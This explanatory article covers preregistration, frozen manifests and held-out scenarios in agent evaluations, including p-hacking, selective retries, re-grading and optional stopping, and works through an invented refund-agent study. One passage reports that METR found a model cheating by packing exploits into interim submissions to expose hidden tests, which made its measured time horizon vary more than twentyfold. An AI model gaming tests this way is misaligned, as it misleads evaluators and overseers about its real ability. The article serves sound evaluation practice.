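# Preregistration and frozen manifests in held-out evaluations of language-model agents

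## What is a frozen, held-out agent evaluation?

An agent evaluation tests a language model on tasks that take several steps. The model reads an instruction, calls tools, reads the results, and continues until it finishes or gives up. The evaluation is frozen if the people running it fixed the test cases, software and counting rules at a recorded time before the tested model ran. It is held out if the test cases influenced no earlier decision about the agent, the change under test or the analysis. Freezing comes from medicine and psychology, where it is called preregistration, while the practice of holding out a test set comes from machine learning.

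### A single episode

In an invented example, an agent handles refund requests in a simulated online shop. A customer writes that the $60 headphones she bought 38 days ago have stopped working in one ear, and asks for a refund. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, or for 90 if the goods are faulty. The agent looks up the order, opens the policy, sees that 30 days have passed, and refuses. A short program then checks the shop's records for the correct outcome, a $60 refund, finds none, and marks the run as a failure.

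The *agent* is the language model together with the software that runs it. That software, the *harness*, gives the model its prompts and tools, carries out its actions and records what happens. The customer's message, the order on file, the policy, the tools and the rule for success make up one *scenario*, and one run of one agent on one scenario under one condition is an *episode*. The program that marked the refusal as wrong is the *grader*; a grader can also be another model or a person. The *outcome* is the result under study, here whether the agent decided correctly. Whether the shop software started properly is a technical fact and not an outcome, so a team can check it beforehand without learning how well the agent will do.

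Terminology varies between sources. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a scenario a task and an episode a trial, and splits the harness into a part that lets the model act and a part that runs and grades the tests. It also uses "outcome" differently, to mean the final state of the environment, such as whether a flight reservation exists in the database. The grader determines success or failure from that state.

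### Preregistration, from drug trials to language models

A preregistration is a dated statement of hypotheses, methods and analysis, made before the outcomes exist. Medical researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s, originally to help recruit participants (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023, *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*). The argument for registries that eventually prevailed was that investigators and drug companies published the trials that came out well and left others unpublished. In 1986 John Simes compared two meta-analyses of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, one using only published trials and one using registered trials, and got different answers. In *Registering transparency*, Fernández-González (2023) places the turning point in 2004, when New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for withholding negative findings about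 giving its antidepressant Paxil to children. That September a committee of medical journal editors announced that their journals would consider only trials entered in a public registry, and in 2006 the World Health Organization opened a platform linking the registries.

In the mid-1970s, the parapsychologist Martin Johnson started a scheme at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* for reviewing studies before anyone collected the data. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe it as a prototype of a publishing model usually thought recent. Mainstream psychologists took up preregistration in earnest only after their replication crisis. In the best-known figures, which Vaccaro (2026) cites in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, 97% of the original studies in a large 2015 project had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36% of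 the replications. Machine learning researchers turned to preregistration later still. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, urged the field to borrow psychology's reforms. Van Miltenburg and colleagues (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, proposed preregistration for research on language processing, where they found that the word hardly appeared in the literature. Søgaard and colleagues later found that two conference workshops on preregistration, in 2019 and 2021, had changed little. Vaccaro proposes preregistration for behavioural experiments with language models as subjects, which are related to, but different from, tests of whether an agent does its job.

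These reformers want a visible distinction between confirmatory and exploratory analysis. A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the researcher fixed before seeing the data, while an exploratory one searches the data for hypotheses worth testing. The distinction matters because a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, assumes that the researcher chose the comparison in advance. Someone who tries twenty independent comparisons where there is no real effect has a 64% chance of finding at least one with p below 0.05. Exploration is still worth doing. Søgaard and colleagues give the example of a study of a multilingual language model in which the researchers could hardly have foreseen which differences between languages would be interesting. Presenting such a finding as though it had been predicted is harmful. *On “Confirmatory”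 Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* points out that people also do this unintentionally.

### Why a test set is not enough

The standard way for machine-learning researchers to avoid fooling themselves is to fit candidate models on one portion of the data, choose among them on a second, and measure the winner on a third, the test set, which they are supposed to use once. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, accept this logic but list the choices it leaves open: what to predict, how to filter the data, which metric to report, and which baselines to compare against. In one of their examples, about how far a social-media post will spread, predicting whether a post will get at least ten re-posts yields accuracies close to 100%, while a model with the same data and specification that predicts the number of re-posts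 explains about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the more flattering result without misusing the test set. Hofman and colleagues therefore want researchers to preregister twice, once before training and once before testing.

With agents the problem is larger, because the fixed test cases reach the model only through a harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% with a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised old conversation instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with another, at the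 same reasoning effort and on the same set of games. Both organisations disclosed these differences, and ARC Prize publishes both scores with the harness labelled. But a laboratory could try two harnesses, publish only one score, and still truthfully say that it had not changed the test cases.

Prompts, retries and exclusions are open in the same way. If the model refuses, or returns something the software cannot read, the team can run the episode again, drop it or count it as a failure, and Vaccaro warns that this choice alone can substantially affect results. The grader may leave the most room for choice. Anthropic describes an example evaluation of a refund conversation that combines four criteria: a check that the refund went through, a list of required tool calls, a limit of ten turns and a model's judgement of whether the agent showed empathy. A team could require all four, weight them,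 or drop the empathy criterion without reporting the change. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports locking its whole evaluation specification before collecting any production data because criteria in ordinary language are especially easy to reword after an inconvenient result.

A preregistration fixes these choices in advance, but it does not require fresh test cases. Researchers also preregister analyses of existing data, and *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* argues for this practice. A thought experiment by Søgaard and colleagues shows the weakness. Hippocrates examines ten soldiers with brain injuries, notices a pattern, preregisters it as a hypothesis, and then tests it on the same ten soldiers. Although he follows his dated plan exactly, he already knew the result he predicted.

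### Frozen and held out are separate properties

A study can be frozen without being held out. Suppose the team in the invented refund example drafts a reminder for its agent while watching it fail on forty scenarios, then freezes every file, records the date and runs the same forty again. Nobody can then change a rule unnoticed. But the team wrote the reminder to suit those forty scenarios, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how the agent would do on new ones.

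A study can also be held out without being frozen. Suppose the invented team commissions forty new scenarios that nobody working on the agent has seen, runs them, dislikes the result and decides that the grader was too strict about partial refunds. The team may be right about the grader, and the scenarios were still held out, but the study wasn't frozen because the team chose the scoring rule after seeing the results.

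A study can also lose its held-out status partway through. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of whether one-off audits catch the damage agents do, holds out models, whereas most studies hold out scenarios. Its plan names four models for design and tuning, three more for the real test, and a replacement in case one proves unusable. A git tag, which is a named marker in a version-control system, fixes the harness and the tasks. If anyone repairs the harness after a reserved model has run, that model no longer counts as held out, and that part of the study restarts with a fresh one. A freeze alone would let the team disclose the repair and continue with the same model. Readers would know exactly what changed, but the model's earlier results would have influenced the harness used to test it again.

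*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, combines freezing with held-out data. For each model, a single repository commit locked the predictions, the numerical pass thresholds and the held-out data files before any held-out result for that model existed. However, the thresholds for later models drew on lessons from earlier ones.

### The order of work

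For the invented refund study the sequence would be:

1. Develop the agent, the harness and the reminder on development scenarios, looking at results as often as needed.
2. Check that the held-out scenarios work, without looking at the tested agent's outcomes. A scripted sequence of actions (a *reference policy*) can issue the correct refund, for instance, to show that the scenario is solvable and that the grader accepts the right answer.
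3. Freeze everything in a *manifest*, a list of every file, version and setting, with a hash (a short fingerprint) for each file.
4. Run every scheduled episode.
5. Score the recorded episodes with the frozen grader and the frozen analysis.
6. Report the lot, including any *deviation*, meaning any departure from the plan.

Before step 1, evaluators have to decide which scenarios are off limits. *SkillZip Pro* (2026) tests a method for compressing the packaged skills that agents load as they work. Its protocol first fixes the benchmark versions, the split of tasks into development, validation and test, and the groups of tasks that share a template. It later fixes the code, the prompts, the model versions and the margin by which the compressed skills may do worse and still pass. The next step is an audit of the compressed output, followed by the held-out tasks. If anyone repairs something after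 the freeze, the experiment becomes a new revision and the affected baselines are run again.

These steps can be quick. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a study of agents that inherit out-of-date memories, gives the times for a 900-episode experiment run on 26 August 2026. The researchers committed the manifest at 21:13 UTC, made the first model call at 22:19 and the last at 22:56, and locked the raw files 49 seconds later. They then ran the frozen analysis once. The paper reports no errors, retries or deviations.

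### The refund study and the sign test

The invented refund study tests whether a one-line reminder to re-read the refund policy raises the number of correct decisions. The agent handles each of 40 held-out scenarios once with the reminder and once without, for a total of 80 episodes. Nothing else differs between the two conditions. The frozen plan specifies one confirmatory analysis, an exact two-sided sign test with a threshold of 0.05. If the team later notices that the reminder helped mainly with faulty goods, that finding is exploratory.

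Each scenario gives a pair of outcomes, one per condition. In many scenarios, the agent will be right in both conditions or wrong in both. Those pairs don't show which condition is better, so the test uses only the *discordant pairs*, the scenarios where the agent was right in one condition and wrong in the other.

Now suppose the reminder does nothing. There will still be discordant pairs, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. If the agent has a 70% chance of deciding a given scenario correctly in either condition, and the two runs are independent, the chance that only the run with the reminder succeeds is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The chance that only the run without it succeeds is 0.3 × 0.7, the same 0.21. (With that success rate throughout, about 17 of the 40 pairs would be discordant by luck alone.) The two chances stay equal whatever the success rate is, even if it differs from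 scenario to scenario. Under the hypothesis of no effect, then, each discordant pair is the toss of a fair coin, and the test asks how surprising the observed run of heads and tails would be. With n discordant pairs, of which the larger side has m, the p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n, m) + C(n, m+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

capped at 1, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. The doubling makes the test two-sided, which is right here because a reminder might also do harm, say by making the agent refuse valid requests. "Exact" means that the figure comes from counting the possibilities and not from an approximation that needs a large sample. The test does assume that the scenarios are independent of one another; forty rewordings of one refund request would not be forty coin tosses.

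If all the discordant pairs favour the reminder, p is 2/32 (0.063) with five pairs and 2/64 (0.031) with six. A study with fewer than six discordant pairs therefore cannot reach p < 0.05, however well the reminder does. The p-value also does not measure the size of the effect, so the team should report the counts beside it. If ten pairs were discordant and split eight to two in favour of the reminder, it would have gained a net six decisions in forty, or 15 percentage points, with p = 112/1024, about 0.109.

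That would miss the threshold. But if the failed episode in one of the two scenarios that went against the reminder were re-graded as a success, the pair would agree, the split would be eight to one, and p would be 20/512, or about 0.039. Dropping that scenario from the study would give the same p.

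## What goes wrong when choices can follow the results?

Anyone who sees results before settling the rules can bias a study without meaning to. A team that drops a scenario usually has a reason that a colleague would accept, such as an ambiguous customer message or a grader that mishandled a partial refund. But the team looked for that reason only because the scenario didn't give the result it wanted.

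Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed that individually defensible choices can lead a study to a false result. They played 20 undergraduates either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control tune, and found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040). The participants were real and each statistical step was legitimate, but the researchers had exploited the ordinary freedom to make decisions during a study. They attribute such findings to ambiguity about the right decision combined with the wish for a significant result, not to malice. In about 30 articles from one journal, they found researchers discarding reaction times as "too fast" under rules that ranged from the fastest 2.5% to anything under 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one produces a significant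 result.

Psychologists ran studies too small to detect most real effects, yet they kept getting positive results. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2017) argue in their review *Psychology's Renaissance* that flexible analysis produced those results, and that nobody noticed for so long because researchers took the results to mean their samples were large enough.

### Dropping scenarios

Suppose that 14 of the 40 scenarios in the invented refund study turn out discordant, nine in favour of the reminder and five in favour of the plain version. The sign test gives

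p = 2 × (2002 + 1001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 6946/16384 ≈ 0.42,

which is no evidence that the reminder does anything. The team is puzzled and reads the five transcripts in which the reminder seemed to do harm. In one, the customer never says when the fault appeared. In another, two pages of the shop's policy disagree. By the end of the afternoon the team has struck out four of the five as "broken". Nine to one remains, and p = 22/1024 ≈ 0.021. On the way there p falls from 0.42 to 0.27, 0.15 and 0.065, so a team that checks after each removal can see how many more it needs. The apparent benefit grows too, from a net four decisions in 40 (10 percentage points) to eight in 36 (22 points).

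All four scenarios may be faulty, but nobody read the nine favourable ones with the same suspicion. If the same share of those had comparable faults, about seven of them would be removed too, leaving a split of two to one and a p-value of 1. Removing scenarios does not harm the test if the rule for removal does not depend on which condition won. A team can look for such faults before the run, when the results cannot influence what it removes.

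Simmons and colleagues ask researchers who exclude observations to also report the result with those observations included. Readers of the refund study would then see 0.42 next to 0.021 and could judge the four exclusions for themselves. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) asks the same of studies that use language models as instruments, because nobody can tell whether a choice introduced a bias unless researchers report what they discarded or replaced, and why.

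In a small study, one task can determine the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054 overall and by 0.300 on one task. If the overall lead is a plain average, the other four tasks together slightly favored the other configuration, so the choice to include or exclude that one task decides which configuration wins.

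### Re-running failures and rewording scenarios

An agent that fails a scenario may well pass it on the next attempt. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reports an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect on a larger scale, running three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each, on 500 software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 episodes. The score on the whole benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation.

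Giving an agent extra attempts and counting any success raises its score even if the agent has not improved. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% when any success in five attempts counted, and 15.5% when all five had to succeed. Each figure is fair to report if the reader knows how attempts were counted.

Repeating failed episodes distorts a comparison more when only one condition gets the repeats. Suppose the refund agent succeeds 70% of the time with or without the reminder, so the reminder has no effect. The team watches the reminder condition closely because it cares more about that one, and repeats any failed episode that looks like a glitch, such as one with a slow tool call or an odd error message. If it ends up repeating every failure once, the success rate with the reminder becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, while the plain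 version stays at 0.70, an apparent gain of 21 percentage points. On 40 scenarios, about eleven would favour the reminder and two or three the plain version, which gives p = 0.022 with two or 0.057 with three. Repeating failures in both conditions would keep the comparison fair, but both success rates would be higher than customers would see with one attempt.

Rewording a failed scenario has the same effect, since the agent has to try the new version. Even if the new wording is no easier, the agent in this example will pass 70% of the reworded scenarios, and the team will conclude that the old wording was the problem.

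### Changing the grader

Re-grading takes even less work, because the team doesn't have to run the agent again. If the grader is a language model, the team can also adjust its prompt. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) had the model Mistral label texts by their stance on abortion. Mistral labeled 37.1% of the texts as against abortion when the prompt stressed safety and 53.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Both prompts are reasonable, and both figures were well below the 67.5% in the reference labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) distinguishes this from ordinary p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses of the same data until one is significant. Changing the model's configuration changes the labels that make up the data, which can hide a real effect or create a false one. The same study can also involve p-hacking.

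In June 2026 a grading decision moved the result of one agent evaluation by a factor of more than twenty. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, summarises a model's ability as a *50% time horizon*: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators estimate an expert's time on each task and then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than for any public model it had run on the same harness. In some tasks the model packed exploits into its interim submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR gave the result under three counting rules:

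| How cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that at 11.3 hours Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A developer free to choose between these figures after seeing them could present the model as either unremarkable or a huge leap, and could defend either choice in good faith. The argument for the higher figure is that a model that finds the hidden tests has shown some skill.

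METR had a standing rule, applied it, and published the alternatives, but it declined to treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. The rule determined which figure METR reported first, but that figure still depended on how much cheating METR had detected, and METR believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats. Discarding the cheating attempts was not neutral either, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

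### Adding runs until a threshold is met

Stopping data collection when the result looks good is called *optional stopping*. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop on the basis of interim results, and many researchers they spoke to themselves thought the practice harmless. In their simulations, a researcher who tests once at 20 observations per condition, then adds ten more and tests again if the result is not significant, has a false-positive rate of 7.7% instead of 5%. The rate reaches 22% for a researcher who starts at ten per condition and tests after every addition, up to 50.

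Suppose the reminder in the refund study does nothing, and the team keeps adding scenarios, computes the sign test after each new discordant pair from the sixth to the twentieth, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. Counting the possible sequences of wins and losses gives a 10.7% chance of stopping with a "significant" result. A single test at the twentieth pair would give 4.1%, rather than exactly 5%, because the counts are whole numbers. Testing early is risky because p falls below 0.05 if the first six pairs all favor the same side, which happens by chance in one study out of 32.

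Comparing several models at once increases the risk of false findings. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and examined it 200 times as results came in. Standard methods at a nominal 5% error level produced at least one false statement about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the method. The temptation to keep adding data is strong in computer experiments because more data is so easy to generate. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) points out that rerunning a deterministic simulation at a larger size with the same random seed is not a fresh start, because the new data contain all the old data, including any lucky streak.

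Researchers disagree about whether to call this an inflated error rate. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that a researcher who hides earlier looks can draw a conclusion only about the final sample, and that the higher rate belongs to the series of tests, not to the one reported. This correctly separates the two rates, but a shop deciding whether to install the reminder wants to know how often a team working this way would announce a success when there was none, which is 10.7% in the example.

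An evaluation can also stop early legitimately. Khosravi and Huo construct intervals that remain valid however often anyone checks the results, and they report little loss of power from a single check made halfway through or later. Their method requires a set of models fixed in advance and, on a fixed benchmark, a random order of items. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends a Bayesian rule under which the evaluation continues until the estimate is precise enough for its purpose. A Bayesian conclusion depends on the data and the prior assumptions, not on the reason for stopping, and a rule about precision depends little on which side is ahead. The rule assumes that the items come from a well-defined population and that the model behaves consistently throughout. Random ordering helps here too, but the evaluation framework inspect_ai shuffles samples only if the user asks.

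### Choosing which model or metric to report

If there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding none, so k independent tests have a 1 − 0.95ᵏ chance of producing at least one false positive. If two agents don't differ in accuracy, cost, number of tool calls, politeness or speed, a team that tests all five and writes up whichever difference is significant has a 23% chance of reporting a false positive, assuming the tests are independent.

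Choosing the best of several variants exaggerates its score. Suppose ten versions of a prompt all have a true success rate of 50%, and each runs once on 40 scenarios. The standard error of each score, meaning its typical distance from the truth, is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or 7.9 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best score is therefore expected to be 1.54 × 7.9 ≈ 12 points too high, and a team that reports only that score will publish about 62% instead of 50%.

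| Number of tests or variants, k | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected excess of the best variant, 40 scenarios | The same, 400 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 23% | 9 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 40% | 12 points | 4 points |
| 20 | 64% | 15 points | 5 points |

Real studies usually fall below these figures because their tests and variants are not independent. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher with two correlated measures who could report either one or their average, and found a false-positive rate of 9.5%; three independent tests would give 14%. If the agent always passes some scenarios and always fails others, scores vary less by chance and the winner's excess shrinks. But combining different kinds of choices raises the false-positive rate. It reached 60.7% when the simulated researcher had the two measures, the ten optional extra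 observations, a choice of whether and how to adjust for gender, and the option to drop one of three conditions.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, looked for the winner's excess in real prompt tuning. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, and compared the best observed score with a reference value for the whole tuning procedure. The winner's score exceeded the reference by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method, which was enough to reverse some conclusions. For Yi-1.5 on mathematics, at one tuning budget, the default prompt scored 19.6% and the reference value for tuning was 19.3%, but the winning prompt's reported score was 21.4%, so a slight loss looked like a gain. Part of the winner's lead may reflect a better prompt rather than luck, because the reference value spreads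 its weight over all the shortlisted prompts, and a prompt that scores ten points higher gets only about a tenth more weight.

The same selection can happen with entire models. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users choose between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that an unstated policy let some developers test several variants privately and withhold the scores they disliked. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. If all 27 had been equally good, the best would on average have scored about two standard errors above its true level. Presumably they were not equally good, and trying variants is a normal part of development. But the public saw a score without knowing how many others stood behind it. (Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.)

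### Choices that nobody counts

In the cases so far, the team could have listed what it tried. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a harder case, in which a researcher performs only one analysis and still has a multiple-comparisons problem. Suppose the team looks at the refund results and tests the reminder's effect only where it seemed to help, whether that was with faulty goods or late returns. The team runs one test, but its choice of test depended on the results, so the p-value no longer has its stated meaning. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (Gelman, 2018) argues that a researcher who made only one comparison still has this problem if different data would have led to a different comparison. Gelman sees little difference between choices in the analysis and choices in preparing the data.

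Vaccaro lists 31 such choices in experiments on language models, in seven groups that range from selecting the model to reporting the results. Some are easy to overlook, such as allowing one condition more tokens or turns, clearing the agent's memory between trials, and changing how many requests run in parallel.

To show how much such choices can matter, she ran an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull a later estimate towards it. She tested every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. She scored each on an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if it attracts the estimate. Human studies typically give 0.3 to 0.6. Her results ranged from below zero, where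 estimates move away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could pick three models from different families, report consistent human-like anchoring in all of them, and appear to have done a robustness check.

Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and takes no position on whether the models really anchor. The range of the 2,430 results doesn't measure how far an honest researcher would be misled, because models may differ from each other and questions about some quantities may produce more anchoring than questions about others. The range does show that readers can infer little about the other results from a single reported specification.

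Vaccaro argues that this is worse with language models because experiments on them are cheap and leave many choices open. Experiments on people also leave many choices open, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many a researcher can try. Traditional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their test sets and metrics are fixed. Horton and colleagues, whom she quotes, draw the opposite conclusion, that preregistration has little point if an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap repetition is what makes an unreported search easy, and that publishing the code doesn't help because it reproduces the final experiment and none of the abandoned attempts. Her argument is stronger, although Horton and colleagues are right that a filing date alone proves little when, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*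 (2026) observes, anyone can run a released model immediately and repeatedly.

Her cost argument needs an adjustment for agents. Episodes in Bjarnason and colleagues' study averaged about 426,000 tokens each, so the 80 episodes of the refund study would need about 34 million. That may discourage a team from running the study twenty times, but not from re-grading the recorded episodes or dropping four of them, which costs almost nothing.

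### What a freeze can and cannot stop

A freeze stops a choice in the sense that the team can't make it after seeing the results and still truthfully claim to have followed the plan. The team can still edit its files, and some later changes are justified, such as repairing a grader that crashes on valid answers. In those cases, the freeze only ensures that readers can see the change and ask for the results with and without it. The table assumes that the plan covers the choice in question and that someone compares the report with the plan.

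| Threat | In the refund study | Effect of a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the metric or test afterwards | Reporting politeness because accuracy showed nothing | Stops it: the plan names one confirmatory analysis |
| Adding runs until p < 0.05 | Commissioning ten more scenarios at p = 0.08 | Stops it: the plan fixes the number or a valid stopping rule |
| Re-running failures selectively | Repeating "glitches" only with the reminder | Stops it: the plan says which errors earn a retry, in both conditions |
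| Reporting the best of several variants tried after the freeze | Testing ten reminders and publishing one | Stops it: the manifest contains one reminder |
| Dropping or rewording a scenario after the run | Striking out four of the five unfavourable ones | Makes it visible: readers can ask for p = 0.42 as well as 0.021 |
| Repairing the grader after the run | Accepting partial refunds after all | Makes it visible: the grader's hash no longer matches |
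| A poor measure | Counting a refund as correct although the agent guessed | Leaves it untouched: the team measures the wrong thing consistently |
| A leaked scenario | The model saw the test cases in training | Leaves it untouched: a hash shows that a file is unchanged, not that it is unseen |
| A choice made before the freeze | Trying ten reminders on the test scenarios, then freezing the best | Leaves it untouched, unless the plan discloses the earlier trials |
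| Ordinary bad luck | A useless reminder wins by chance | Leaves it untouched: up to 5% of tests of useless reminders still come out significant |

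## What does the manifest have to fix?

A freeze protects only the choices the team wrote down. If the refund team hashes every file but has no rule for unreadable replies, it can still decide after the run whether to drop them. If it has the rule but leaves the harness out of the manifest, it can still change the code that determines which replies are readable. So a manifest needs both an inventory of files, versions and settings, and decision rules for getting from the recorded episodes to a conclusion.

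*Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026), which tests software for quantum computers, records both the files and the rule for counting defects in one manifest. For every file that contributes to a verdict, the manifest lists the path, role, size and hash. It also lists the library versions, the commit, and whether the working copy contained uncommitted changes, which a commit hash alone would not show. The manifest includes the rule for which defects may enter the final count so that nobody can change the rule after seeing a result.

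### The inventory

For the invented refund study, the inventory would look like this:

| Field | What the team records | Later choice it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario files | All 40, by name and hash | Dropping, swapping or rewording a scenario |
| Seeds | The numbers behind the random order and any generated customer details | Redrawing until an easier set comes up |
| Starting state | A copy of the shop's database | Moving a purchase date so that a refund is plainly due |
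| Prompts | The complete text, with and without the reminder | Polishing the reminder after the first failures |
| Tools | Their code and the descriptions the model reads | Adding a tool that works out the return deadline |
| Harness | The commit | Changing how much of the conversation the model keeps |
| Container image | Its digest | Running on newer software that behaves differently |
| Model identifier | Full dated name, provider and API version | Switching to whichever version scored better |
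| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, longest permitted reply | Tuning them until the reminder helps |
| Budgets | Steps, time and money per episode | Giving one condition more room |
| Grader | Its code, or the prompt and model version if a model grades | Accepting partial refunds after all |
| Analysis script | The code that counts pairs and computes p | Trying a different test |

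Some of these fields are easy to fill in with too little detail. Vaccaro asks for verbatim prompts, because small changes in wording or formatting can alter a model's behaviour. She also asks for the exact model version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview", where many papers would give only "GPT-4". For an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, she asks for a hash of the exact checkpoint and the quantization scheme, which is the reduced precision used to store the model's numbers.

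The manifest also has to fix the container image, which is a packaged copy of the libraries and programs that a test runs in. People usually refer to an image by a tag such as "latest", but the owner can later attach the same tag to a different image. The manifest should record the image's digest instead, because a digest is a hash of the image's contents and so can refer to only one image. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) gives the example of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks whose setup instructions contain no digest. Someone who follows them a year later may get a different environment. Recording the recipe for building the image doesn't help much, because two people can follow the same recipe and get different images.

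The starting state has to include whatever the software depends on. In *Relic* (2026), where agents work on software projects, some tasks start from a complete repository, including the lock files that list the exact version of each dependency. A hash digest identifies the whole starting tree. Digests can also confirm that the compared methods received the same input, as in *SkillZip Pro*, which requires every compressor to run on source files with the same digests.

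### The decision rules

An exclusion rule has to separate a broken test from a failed agent. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated office software that changes while they work. In one task, a clinic session moves to another location after the agent has seen the old one. The evaluation first checks that the episode was valid, meaning that the change happened when it should have and the agent received the screens it was meant to receive. It then checks whether the agent succeeded. A faulty test therefore can't count against the agent. A team also can't excuse real failures, because an agent that runs out of steps in a valid episode has failed.

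Retry and stopping rules take only a line each, as the refund manifest below shows. Rules may also be conditional, as long as the team states beforehand what it will do in each case. In Vaccaro's example, the team adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20% and uses harder items if it exceeds 90%.

The hypothesis and the significance threshold are standard parts of a preregistration. Fewer teams write the interpretation in advance, although an unclear result can be interpreted in several ways. If the reminder wins eight pairs to two, with p = 0.109, the refund team could call the result "promising", "inconclusive" or "no effect". *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of the databases in which agents keep their memories, froze the text for each possible outcome of one experiment before scoring it. One of that experiment's predictions failed and another held. In a different experiment,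 part of the frozen text for a failed prediction was defective, so the researchers struck it out and entered the correction in a record of deviations, which lets readers see who changed the text and when.

### A manifest for the refund study

The hashes below are invented and shortened, like the study itself.

```
INVENTED EXAMPLE: does a reminder improve refund decisions?
frozen: 2026-10-05 09:00 UTC       replaces: nothing (first freeze)

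INVENTORY
scenarios/01.json to 40.json       one hash each (01: 8c1f...)
shop/start_state.sql               52ae...
prompts/plain.txt                  b07d...
prompts/reminder.txt               e913...
tools/shop_tools.py                1d64...
grader/check_refund.py             a2f8...
analysis/sign_test.py              7730...
harness and runner                 commit 3f9c2e1, nothing uncommitted
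container image                    sha256:c45b...
model                              example-model-2026-08-14 (hosted, no hash)
sampling                           temperature 1.0; 2,000 tokens per reply
budget per episode                 30 steps; 10 minutes; $2
random seed                        417

The manifest fixes the hypothesis that the reminder changes the share of correct decisions. The study runs 40 scenarios in two conditions, for a total of 80 episodes, with no early stopping or additions. Both conditions of a scenario run back to back, and the seed determines which goes first. If the shop fails to start, the study excludes that scenario from both conditions. It allows one retry if the provider returns an error before the first reply. A wrong decision, no decision, an unreadable reply, or a used-up budget counts as a failure. The analysis uses an exact two-sided sign test on discordant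 pairs, with a threshold of 0.05. The manifest also fixes the wording of the conclusion. If p < 0.05, the report says, "The reminder raised [lowered] correct decisions." Otherwise, it says, "The study did not detect an effect," and adds, "It could not have detected one," if there are fewer than 6 discordant pairs.

HASH OF ALL LINES ABOVE            d08b...
```

### How the runner enforces it

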